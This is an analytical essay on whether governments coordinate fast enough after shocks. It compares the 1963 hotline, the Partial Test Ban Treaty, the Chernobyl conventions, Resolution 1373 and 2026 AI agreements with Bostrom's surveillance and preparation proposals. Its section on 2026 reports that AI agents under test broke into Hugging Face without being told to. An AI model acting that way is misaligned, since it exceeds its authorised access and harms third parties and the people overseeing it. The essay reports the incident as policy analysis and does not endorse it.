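During the missile crisis of October 1962, a letter between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive. On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker. The two governments agreed on a direct link, the "hotline", on 20 June 1963, and it was working by 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, one by cable and one by radio. It was cheap, needed the consent of only two governments and did not oblige either of them to do anything in a crisis. The United States had already called for faster communication in its disarmament proposals of April 1962. The leaders first made serious use of the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they explained their intentions and fleet movements to each other.

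American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in ten days, from 15 to 25 July 1963. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. But the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In the summer of that year, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on how to detect tests in the atmosphere. Formal talks opened there in October, and all three countries then stopped testing for almost three years.

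By 1962 the main unresolved question was how many inspections it would take to tell an underground test from an earthquake. That August, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans and British offered a draft treaty that avoided the question by leaving out underground tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

Despite the fear of war, the two sides still disagreed about inspections in the months after the crisis. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The deadlock ended only in July 1963, when Khrushchev accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests. The final treaty followed the August 1962 draft closely, though the negotiators dropped an exception for peaceful explosions and added a right to withdraw. Historians also credit public alarm about radioactive fallout and the growing quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, so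 it is hard to say how much of the change the crisis caused.

None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty, all underground, than before it. A complete ban, which the negotiators had wanted in 1958, had no treaty text until 1996 and is still not in force.

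### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Foreign governments were angry about the silence as well as the accident. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system for prompt warning, and a week later the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance.

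The experts met in Vienna on 21 July and finished drafting the notification and assistance conventions in under four weeks. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September. Three states agreed to be bound by the notification convention that day, enough to bring it into force on 27 October, according to IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The assistance convention took effect the following February.

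The experts could build on two sets of voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984. One covered how states should help each other after a nuclear accident, and the other covered which events to report and what information to exchange about releases that cross borders. The two conventions deal with the same subjects. The Soviet Union had evidently not followed the guidelines in April 1986, so the main task that summer was to turn them into legal duties and to agree on which accidents the duties covered.

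Even so, the duties are light. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* requires a state to report an accident if it may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The convention sets no threshold for significance, so the state where the accident happens makes the first judgement. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that most probably came from a Russian plant in the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so Russia may not have broken the convention, but other states had to work out the source for themselves.

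The convention now has 136 parties, but it does nothing to prevent accidents. States took much longer to agree on prevention. In 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on members reviewing one another's reports. The accident had made the danger equally plain in both cases, but reporting an accident causes a government only some embarrassment, whereas common safety standards might oblige it to rebuild or close reactors.

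### Seventeen days in September

On 28 September 2001, in a meeting of about five minutes, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which the United States had drafted. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, deny terrorists refuge, freeze their assets and tighten border controls. Governments had 90 days to report on what they had done.

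The Council could act so quickly because it did not need every country's consent. Under the United Nations Charter, members agree in advance to carry out its decisions, and a decision needs only nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. All five wanted Resolution 1373. Russia, for example, was fighting in Chechnya, and China regarded separatists in Xinjiang as terrorists. The Council's earlier binding decisions had mostly concerned particular countries or conflicts. Resolution 1373 applied to every state and had no time limit, and some international lawyers objected that the Council had begun to legislate.

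Much of the resolution's content also existed already. States had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but by 11 September 2001 only four had ratified it, and it needed 22 to take effect. The resolution imposed some of the convention's main duties on all states. The attacks also sped up ratification, and the convention reached 22 six months later, in March 2002.

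India had proposed a broader convention against terrorism in 1996, and negotiators at the General Assembly were already working on a draft when the attacks happened. They came close to finishing it that autumn but could not agree on who counts as a terrorist, particularly where people are fighting an occupying army. They still had no agreement more than two decades later. The shock was the same, and they already had a forum and a draft, but they needed almost every country to agree.

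The Security Council avoided that dispute by not defining terrorism at all. This left each government free to choose its own definition, and some passed vague laws that they used against their opponents. Because the Council can impose rules on every country within 17 days, its mistakes can also become binding worldwide.

Compliance was uneven. Every member state eventually sent in a first report, an unusually good response for the United Nations, but a state could report a law that it did not enforce. Many poorer countries lacked the banking supervision or border police to do what the resolution required. The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee could not punish them. In 2004 the Council gave the committee a permanent staff of experts, known as CTED, who could visit countries and advise them. CTED was still explaining the requirements in its *Technical guide to the implementation of Security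 Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2017).

In 2021, the head of the United Nations' counter-terrorism office said in a Security Council briefing that the importance of the Council's rapid action could hardly be overstated (UN Security Council, 2021). Yet the *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)*, which covers the years since 2016, still refers to "existing gaps" in states' measures. In the sum R + A + I, agreement (A) took the Council 17 days, but implementation (I) was incomplete after some twenty years.

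### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. Nobody died, but the break-in showed that AI systems could attack a real company without anyone telling them to. By the end of September, employees of AI firms had called for a way to slow the technology down, the United States and China had announced a channel for warnings, and six companies had signed a safety accord.

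The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures that day from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms, and the number later reached 1,171. The employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reasons are that companies think they may be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, so the break-in may have had little to do with the letter.

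The letter makes the modest request that tools be developed, but by December the government had shown little interest. In November President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Companies did some of the work themselves. *AI #197*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI published a measure of how well its basic models predict text and suggested it could help pace the industry. OpenAI also agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. A measure of progress would help companies check whether competitors were slowing down, but publishing one does not oblige anyone to slow down.

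The White House announced the channel with China on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

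Here too, the US and Chinese governments used a forum they already had. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that they resumed official talks about AI in May, after a gap since 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a September round held within their regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of these talks.

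It is harder to tell whether the channel works. Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November. The delay alone is not strong evidence of failure. The Cold War hotline took ten weeks from agreement to operation, and ten weeks from the September announcement would be early December.

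Governments may also have little information to send over the channel. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that American companies have no general duty under federal law to tell the government about dangerous incidents. Bills to require such reports have stalled in Congress. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack technical staff. During the missile crisis, each leader knew what he wanted to tell the other and needed a faster way to send it. An AI company might know about an incident for days before its government had anything to send.

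In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Other officials therefore have no text to apply. In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

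The accord of 29 September also came quickly, less than three months after the break-in. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI promised internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that they fixed any problems. The document is one page long and nobody can enforce it. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

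Like the earlier agreements, the accord had precedents. In 2023, seven AI companies, including four of the six, had promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. By early August 2026, officials and companies were also working on safety measures in a confidential process, which Tucker (2026) describes in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

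The companies did not agree on dates for the main commitments until they met administration officials on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

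The value of the audits will depend on who does them and how much the auditors can see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit clause a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. The law firm Arnold & Porter is a little more hopeful about voluntary commitments. It writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that they can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

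Congress may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But the new Congress does not meet until January, and its incoming leaders were still arguing about which committees should handle AI.

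Another joint response came in early December, after AI companies reported advances in cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the American government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to resist quantum computers). The government said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies could agree on what to recommend because American standards for such codes had existed since 2024. Replacing the old codes in millions of systems will take much longer than issuing a statement.

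### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the agreements on five conditions that might explain how quickly they formed. "Cost" means what the parties had to give up to comply.

| Agreement | Time from shock to agreement | Visible shock | Few necessary parties | Existing forum | Prepared text | Low cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 8 months | Yes | Yes, 2 | Yes, disarmament talks in Geneva | Partly, a 1962 proposal | Yes |
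| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | Yes | Yes, 3 | Yes, talks since 1958 | Yes, a 1962 draft | Fairly low, since underground tests could continue |
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | Yes | Partly, 3 to take effect but more to be useful | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Yes |
| Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Yes | Yes, 9 votes and no veto | Yes, the Security Council | Yes, much of it from a 1999 convention | Low to adopt, high to carry out |
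| US–China AI channel | Under 3 months | Yes | Yes, 2 | Yes, trade consultations | None made public | Yes, so far |
| White House accord | Under 3 months | Yes | Yes, 6 companies and the government | Partly, a confidential process | Partly, promises from 2023 | Yes, so far |

Almost all the conditions were present in almost every case, so the table alone cannot show which of them mattered. Failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 are more informative. The plan met four of the five conditions: it followed Hiroshima, needed mainly two governments to agree, had a new United Nations commission to discuss it and rested on a detailed text. It did not meet the fifth, requiring only small sacrifices, because the Soviet Union would have had to give up its secrecy and the United States its bombs.

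The complete test ban and the rules on reactor safety follow the same pattern. In each case, governments agreed on the less demanding measure soon after a shock, but took years or decades to agree on the more demanding one. India's terrorism convention fits less well. Its main problem was the number of governments that had to accept one definition, so being able to act without universal consent mattered more than how demanding the measure was.

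Fast coordination does not seem to require a visible shock. The molecular biologists before Asilomar and the companies in Project Glasswing both organised within months, before any disaster had happened. It helped that the people who saw the danger largely controlled the dangerous technique. A shock does not guarantee fast coordination either, since negotiations over the Pandemic Agreement were slow even after COVID-19.

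### Fear or preparation?

These cases may suggest that Bostrom's worry is exaggerated, because frightened governments can move fast enough. Resolution 1373 is the best evidence for this. The convention on terrorist financing had existed for 21 months, but almost no governments had ratified it until the attacks gave them a reason to hurry. In July 1963, the Soviet Union accepted much the same test ban it had rejected eleven months earlier. Both cases had a good draft available, but the draft achieved little by itself.

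Governments may instead have moved quickly because they could build on earlier work. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force just under a year after the crisis, but 4.9 years after formal talks opened in 1958. That is not much less than the 5.7 years the Biological Weapons Convention took. If negotiators had started only when the danger appeared and had taken as long, the treaty would have come into force just a few months before the end of the 5.3-year window in the earlier invented example.

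The readings are compatible, because fear made governments willing to accept a measure that earlier work had prepared. Preparation matters less when the measure is simple, as the hotline was, and more when it involves technical questions that take time to answer, such as how to detect a test. None of these six cases shows governments designing a complicated and costly system from nothing in a few months, which a strict response to a black ball might require. This supports Bostrom only weakly, since there are only six cases.

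A direct line can be a form of preparation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before that crisis comes. The 1967 war fits their view, because American and Soviet leaders had set up a working link almost four years before they needed it.

### Only the survivors

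All six agreements followed harm or a near miss that the world survived. After Chernobyl contaminated large parts of Europe, most countries could still send delegates to Vienna, and the United States could still draft a resolution in the same month that the attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people there. These cases show how fast governments can act after a warning they survive, but there may be no such warning with a technology whose first misuse could kill billions.

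Near misses are also a dangerous way to get agreements. The lower end of Kennedy's estimate of the risk of war in the missile crisis was one in three. If every such crisis carried that risk, the chance of getting through three without a war would be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. People remember the hotline as a success partly because the crisis that produced it ended without a war.

A second selection problem is that these cases are famous for being fast. A fair test would count every comparable shock, including those that led to no agreement. For example, the 1984 toxic gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but no global treaty on chemical plant safety followed within months. Nobody has compiled a full list, so we know that shocks sometimes produce fast coordination but not how often.

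## Must the capacity to govern exist before the discovery, and in what form?

If improvised coordination may come too late, then in some cases only a response that people began before the discovery will work. Whether they should begin it depends on what the preparation requires and what else somebody might use it for. Preparation can also take forms other than a government or a police force. In the earlier condition, R + A + I ≤ W, agreeing and building in advance shortens the response, slowing a dangerous technology lengthens the window, and a defence that already works removes the deadline.

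Bostrom's timing argument therefore supports several policies, and waiting is still an option where the window is long. The table gives a rough judgement of what each policy could cope with.

| Policy | Shortest window it could cover | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global governance | Days or weeks, for restraining states | A bad world government would have no rival |
| Surveillance built early and held in reserve | Hours, if it works on the first day | A ready-made tool for tyranny |
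| Narrow measures in likely fields | Hours inside the chosen field, nothing outside it | Fees, delays and limits on legitimate research |
| Agreements with triggers fixed in advance | Days to months, depending on how much is ready | False alarms, and triggers that miss the real danger |
| Protective technology first | Hours once the protection is in place, but that takes years | Research money, and the benefits of whatever is delayed |
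| Waiting | Years, or months if the remedy is cheap | Exposure to every shorter window |

### Strong global governance

A world authority with real power could forbid every state to use a dangerous technology and send inspectors to check. Bostrom suggests it might keep a few nuclear weapons of its own in case a state tried to rearm. It could make decisions in days that take a treaty conference years. But its orders to governments, like a treaty, would not stop one person with a laboratory until police or suppliers acted on them, so Bostrom thinks some dangers would need both global governance and very effective policing.

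Creating such an authority would take coordination, probably of the hardest kind. The nuclear test ban still lacks its last ratifications after 30 years, and it requires far less of a government than accepting a power that could overrule it on matters of survival. Slow coordination makes such an authority attractive, but also makes it hard to create. Bostrom would presumably answer that calm periods have no deadline. He recommends using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling disputes.

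One state could also force the others to comply. Bostrom notes that this may be faster but requires a state so dominant that its power already amounts to a latent form of global governance. Imposition therefore also depends on preparation, because the state must have acquired that power before the discovery. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become this dominant.

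The United States came closest to having the power to impose nuclear controls on other states between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, but it did not impose them. The power to act quickly is of little use if the state that holds it hesitates. Other states would also have good reason to resist any state gaining that power, and their resistance could lead to the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

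### Surveillance in reserve

Bostrom intends his picture of intensive policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", to sound sinister. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to a monitoring station. An officer there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer to explain or send the police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and that savings on ordinary crime might pay for it.

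States could build such a system in advance and use very little of it until a danger appeared. Only this policy in the table is designed for Bostrom's worst case, a window of hours or days. He admits that the reserve version would bring some of the harms of the full one, and calls it a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for people who came to power later, whether they acted from malice, panic or misplaced confidence in their judgement.

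Bostrom proposes requiring consent from each of several independent bodies before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they need. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but every extra consent gives somebody a veto and takes time, which could use up part of the response window if it is only a few hours.

He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If more than one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, that would mean over 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide. This forecast of what frightened people would accept is plausible. But a frightened government that inherited a surveillance system might use it just as harshly, so it is unclear whether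 building the system early would make the response to a crisis more or less harsh.

A reserve system might also fail when it is switched on. Bostrom notes that design flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation, and a system on standby has had little of that. Its software would have to recognise preparations for an attack that nobody had thought of a week earlier. Suppose eight billion people wear the tag and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them each day. Officers would have 800,000 false alarms to check a day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 17,000 people working eight-hour days, which is manageable. If the software, untested against the new danger, flagged one in 100, it would take about 1.7 million people.

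Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, fears that surveillance would create some of the enemies it was built to stop. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance would then produce more such people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

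He supports this with the novel and with studies of totalitarian movements, but does not estimate the numbers. The effect may also be small. If halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as Bostrom suggests, doubling it would raise the risk by roughly as much. A surveillance system that stopped most attacks would still remove far more risk than it added, but one that rarely worked might not.

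### Narrow measures and fixed triggers

Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. Governments could track key biological materials and equipment, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories, make suppliers verify their customers and protect whistleblowers. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies selling DNA than a synthesis machine in every laboratory.

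Measures like these run all the time, so if a danger appears in a field they cover, part of the response is already working before anybody recognises the danger. They do nothing about a surprise in another field, and Bostrom warns that their protection may be temporary. He also points out that people with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer laboratory controls, and that existing controls focus on samples of microbes even though information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

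Even a narrow measure can take a long time to adopt. The American government took almost 20 years to act on the advice to tie research money to DNA screening, though few measures would be much easier for a government to adopt. This delay is a reason to start early, even on modest measures.

In an agreement with a fixed trigger, governments decide in advance what they will do if a particular event occurs. For example, states might agree that once an independent panel confirms a cheap method of making a certain class of virus, DNA suppliers in every member state will stop filling certain orders for 90 days. The states would then have reached agreement before the discovery, leaving only recognition and the parts of implementation they could not prepare. If the suppliers' software could apply the pause automatically, the response might take days.

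The hard part of preparing a response in advance is deciding what should trigger it. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl lets the state where an accident happens judge whether the release matters, so a state with something to hide can decide that it doesn't. A precise threshold avoids that problem, but an unexpected kind of discovery may never cross it.

The same difficulty arises with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to stabilise the competition over AI by having the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's most advanced projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that there is no obvious threshold for attacking and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. Neither country could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory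 without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Pausing by agreement is much less demanding than attacking, but the parties would still need a threshold that both could observe.

### Protection first, or waiting

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because the order in which they arrive matters. He would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a state make bomb fuel in a smaller plant with less energy. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that risk. He would encourage disease monitoring, better air filters and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes.

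In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a complete defence that arrived in year five instead of year seven would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 69 per cent to 7 per cent. Air filters also work against germs that nobody foresaw, but installing them in millions of buildings takes years. For some weapons, there may be no defence to develop. Bostrom accepts that the principle is not a complete solution where destruction keeps the advantage even after both technologies have matured.

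There is also a respectable case for waiting. It requires nothing in advance, creates no machinery for anybody to abuse, and gives governments time to learn which dangers are real. The world waited a long time for binding rules on synthetic viruses and has so far come to no great harm. Waiting makes most sense when the window lasts years and the remedy places little burden on the few parties who have to agree on it. But a government can't tell whether these conditions hold unless it already knows a good deal about the danger.

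### Knowing what to control

David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bostrom cites the book when he concedes that differential development is a difficult strategic task.

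The Collingridge dilemma is an objection to acting early. A government that wanted to prevent nuclear weapons in 1935 would have had to decide which parts of physics to restrict, at a time when leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work. It might well have restricted the wrong parts and held back medicine or electronics.

General capacities partly avoid the dilemma, since a world authority or a surveillance system can be built without knowing which technology it will have to stop. But such broad powers can also stop a great deal that they shouldn't. Narrower measures leave less room for abuse but require more foresight about the coming danger.

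The dilemma also comes in degrees. Scientists sometimes know enough to identify a danger long before anybody can create it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of the most important ones. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria largely depend on the shape of molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

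In December 2024, researchers from several countries warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the four-page article. Several of them had considered making such organisms a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been one of four principal investigators on a large American government grant for research on mirror cells. The J. Craig Venter Institute's announcement *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) confirms that early work had begun but puts the ability to make mirror bacteria at least a decade away.

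The researchers argued that people should not create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in biological safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group also called for an end to funding for the work, according to Portfolio's *Példátlan veszély fenyegeti a földi létet egy baktérium miatt* (2024). Paul Freemont of Imperial College London, who had no part in the report, praised it as responsible research but also wanted scientists to identify the useful applications of mirror chemistry. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce could make good drugs because they break down slowly in the body, and the restriction that most people propose would not apply to them.

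How dangerous a mirror bacterium would be is uncertain, since nobody has observed one. It would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24 News, a Russian-language site, reports that British scientific advisers have also said the reversed structure might hinder infection as well as help the bacterium evade immunity.

By late 2026, scientists had a widely shared norm, but governments had no binding agreement. The researchers' warning had led to meetings in Manchester and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, and to a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026. A scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general had issued its own warning. Plans for states to refuse funding and to control orders for unusual biochemical components were still only proposals. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes the governance options as still under negotiation. It reports that Gérard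 Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific developments, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, says that the voluntary moratorium has held. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in those two years anyway. The moratorium will be tested when a laboratory is close to succeeding. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, report that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They write that people might go ahead because they reject the warning, believe they can control the risk or imagine they could use the organism as a weapon.

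It was easier to act early on mirror bacteria than on the atomic bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons were already in use when experts raised the alarm, and that they gave their owners a strategic advantage. Some people also hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have few benefits, so nobody has to give up much. Mint suggests that the restraint needed five conditions at once: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. One case isn't enough to establish that all five are necessary, though most of them also held when genetic engineers paused their work in 1974.

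Kalra and colleagues think that prevention has to be complete before the first organism exists, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Adjusting the rules as evidence comes in would give little protection, since there are few reliable early warning signs. RAND's web page on the strategy (2026) adds that the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify a mirror organism could spread quickly once somebody had made one. Governments would have ten years or more to respond if they started from the 2024 warning, but no time if they waited for the first organism to appear.

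They therefore advise the American government to start work now, in parallel, on whatever takes longest, such as laws and treaties, and to involve China from the start. They also want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is trying. Cold War governments would have found it very hard to promise the same about nuclear weapons, but the promise is more reasonable here because a state gains nothing by matching a rival's uncontrollable organism.

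The scientists explained the danger in public, which somewhat weakens Bostrom's worry that a warning can itself do harm. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy infeasible, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and think it would breed mistrust. But openness carries little risk when a capability is ten years and a great deal of money away. The same report would have been much riskier if a reader could have acted on it within a week.

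### Looking into the urn

Specialists identified mirror life as a possible black ball before anyone created it, and Ćirković wants people to search systematically for others. He complains that Bostrom treats invention as more or less random and then asks police and governments to deal with the results. He argues that it would make more sense to identify the black balls and avoid inventing them.

Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies and what each depends on, like the "tech tree" in strategy games. Forecasters could build it from expert surveys, patent analysis, simulations and the study of what known physics allows, then combine the results using methods designed for uncertain and conflicting criteria. The map need not be complete. He compares its users to a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every detail of every part but knows what each group of parts does and which are likely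 to fail.

He answers critics who think technology is too complex to map by saying that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. He says the burden of proof is on the sceptic. But these examples also weaken his argument, because they show how badly well-informed people predict technology, and the map would consist of such predictions. The Berkeley physicists who published a step towards plutonium in 1940 knew their subject as well as anyone and did not recognise its importance.

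A good map would also be dangerous, because it would show members of the apocalyptic residual the most destructive inventions within reach and the steps leading to each. Bostrom observes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, but Ćirković does not discuss the problem. Restricting access might help, as the Geneva body that holds the sensitive data on DNA screening does, although its applicants ask for one set of data and a map would cover everything. Smaller maps, drawn up by specialists who can see where their own field is heading, seem more feasible, and the mirror-life report is more or less one of these.

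### The case for openness and growth

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, uses Bostrom's urn to argue against him. New technologies can make old ones less dangerous. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could counter an engineered virus without any surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, Tabarrok argues, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote is then more likely to come out before the danger or with it.

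He is right about the direction of this effect, but it is tiny unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and that people draw in random order. If they draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming out first. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls have a 9/999 chance of coming out together, so the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the black ball rises to about 50.5 per cent.

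His argument for speed is stronger. If all technology advances twice as fast, the gap between a danger and its defence halves, so there is less time for anybody to do harm. In the worked example, with the number of capable people doubling every six months and a complete defence arriving after six years, the chance of a catastrophe before the defence is 26 per cent. If both times are halved, it falls to 14 per cent. But governments would not negotiate any faster, so faster progress hurts if the solution is an agreement rather than an invention. At a 10 per cent risk, the reaction window in the example falls from 5.3 years to 2.9, which is too short for most of the treaties compared earlier.

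Tabarrok is confident that antidotes exist because he assumes civilization is safe once it has every technology. Bostrom does not accept this, and thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons. They disagree less about growth in general, since Bostrom says stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Tabarrok also doubts that governments would pick the right targets. A ban on laser enrichment would bind the companies that want it for power stations and might have little effect on North Korea. Governments may also lack the will to solve problems they have the power to solve, and many still subsidise fossil fuels. His most serious objection is that states can cause such catastrophes themselves. Governments or conquering armies carried out the events that have come nearest to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol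 conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world surveillance state would have strong reasons to crush dissent and to develop the most powerful weapons and AI to keep its position.

This is a strong argument against a single world authority with a panopticon, but a weak one against DNA screening or a pledge not to fund mirror bacteria. Tabarrok himself accepts that moderate international oversight of the riskiest technologies could help.

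### A simple test

A small calculation shows how the danger of abuse compares with the danger of being unprepared. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Over a given period, let

- *q* be the chance that somebody draws a black ball,
- *s* the chance that its window is too short for improvised coordination,
- *e* the chance that the prepared capacity then prevents the catastrophe, and
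- *a* the chance that somebody abuses the capacity with catastrophic results.

Assume that improvisation always works when the window is long enough. Without the capacity, the chance of a catastrophe is *qs*. With it, the chance is roughly *qs*(1 − *e*) + *a*. If both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and running costs are ignored, building the capacity is worthwhile only if

*q* × *s* × *e* > *a*

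With *q* = 1 per cent, *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.6, the left side is 0.3 per cent, so the chance of catastrophic abuse over the whole period would have to stay below that. If a lasting tyranny were twice as bad as the catastrophe it prevented, the limit would be 0.15 per cent.

The objections change different terms. If Ćirković is right that surveillance radicalises people, the capacity prevents less than it seems to, so *e* is lower. Requiring several bodies to consent lowers *a*, but it also lowers *e* if the window is short. Bostrom's point about a panicky project means *a* should count only the abuse that early building adds. If a crisis would create a 0.2 per cent chance of tyranny anyway, and early building raised that chance to 0.4 per cent, *a* would be 0.2 per cent and the project would pass.

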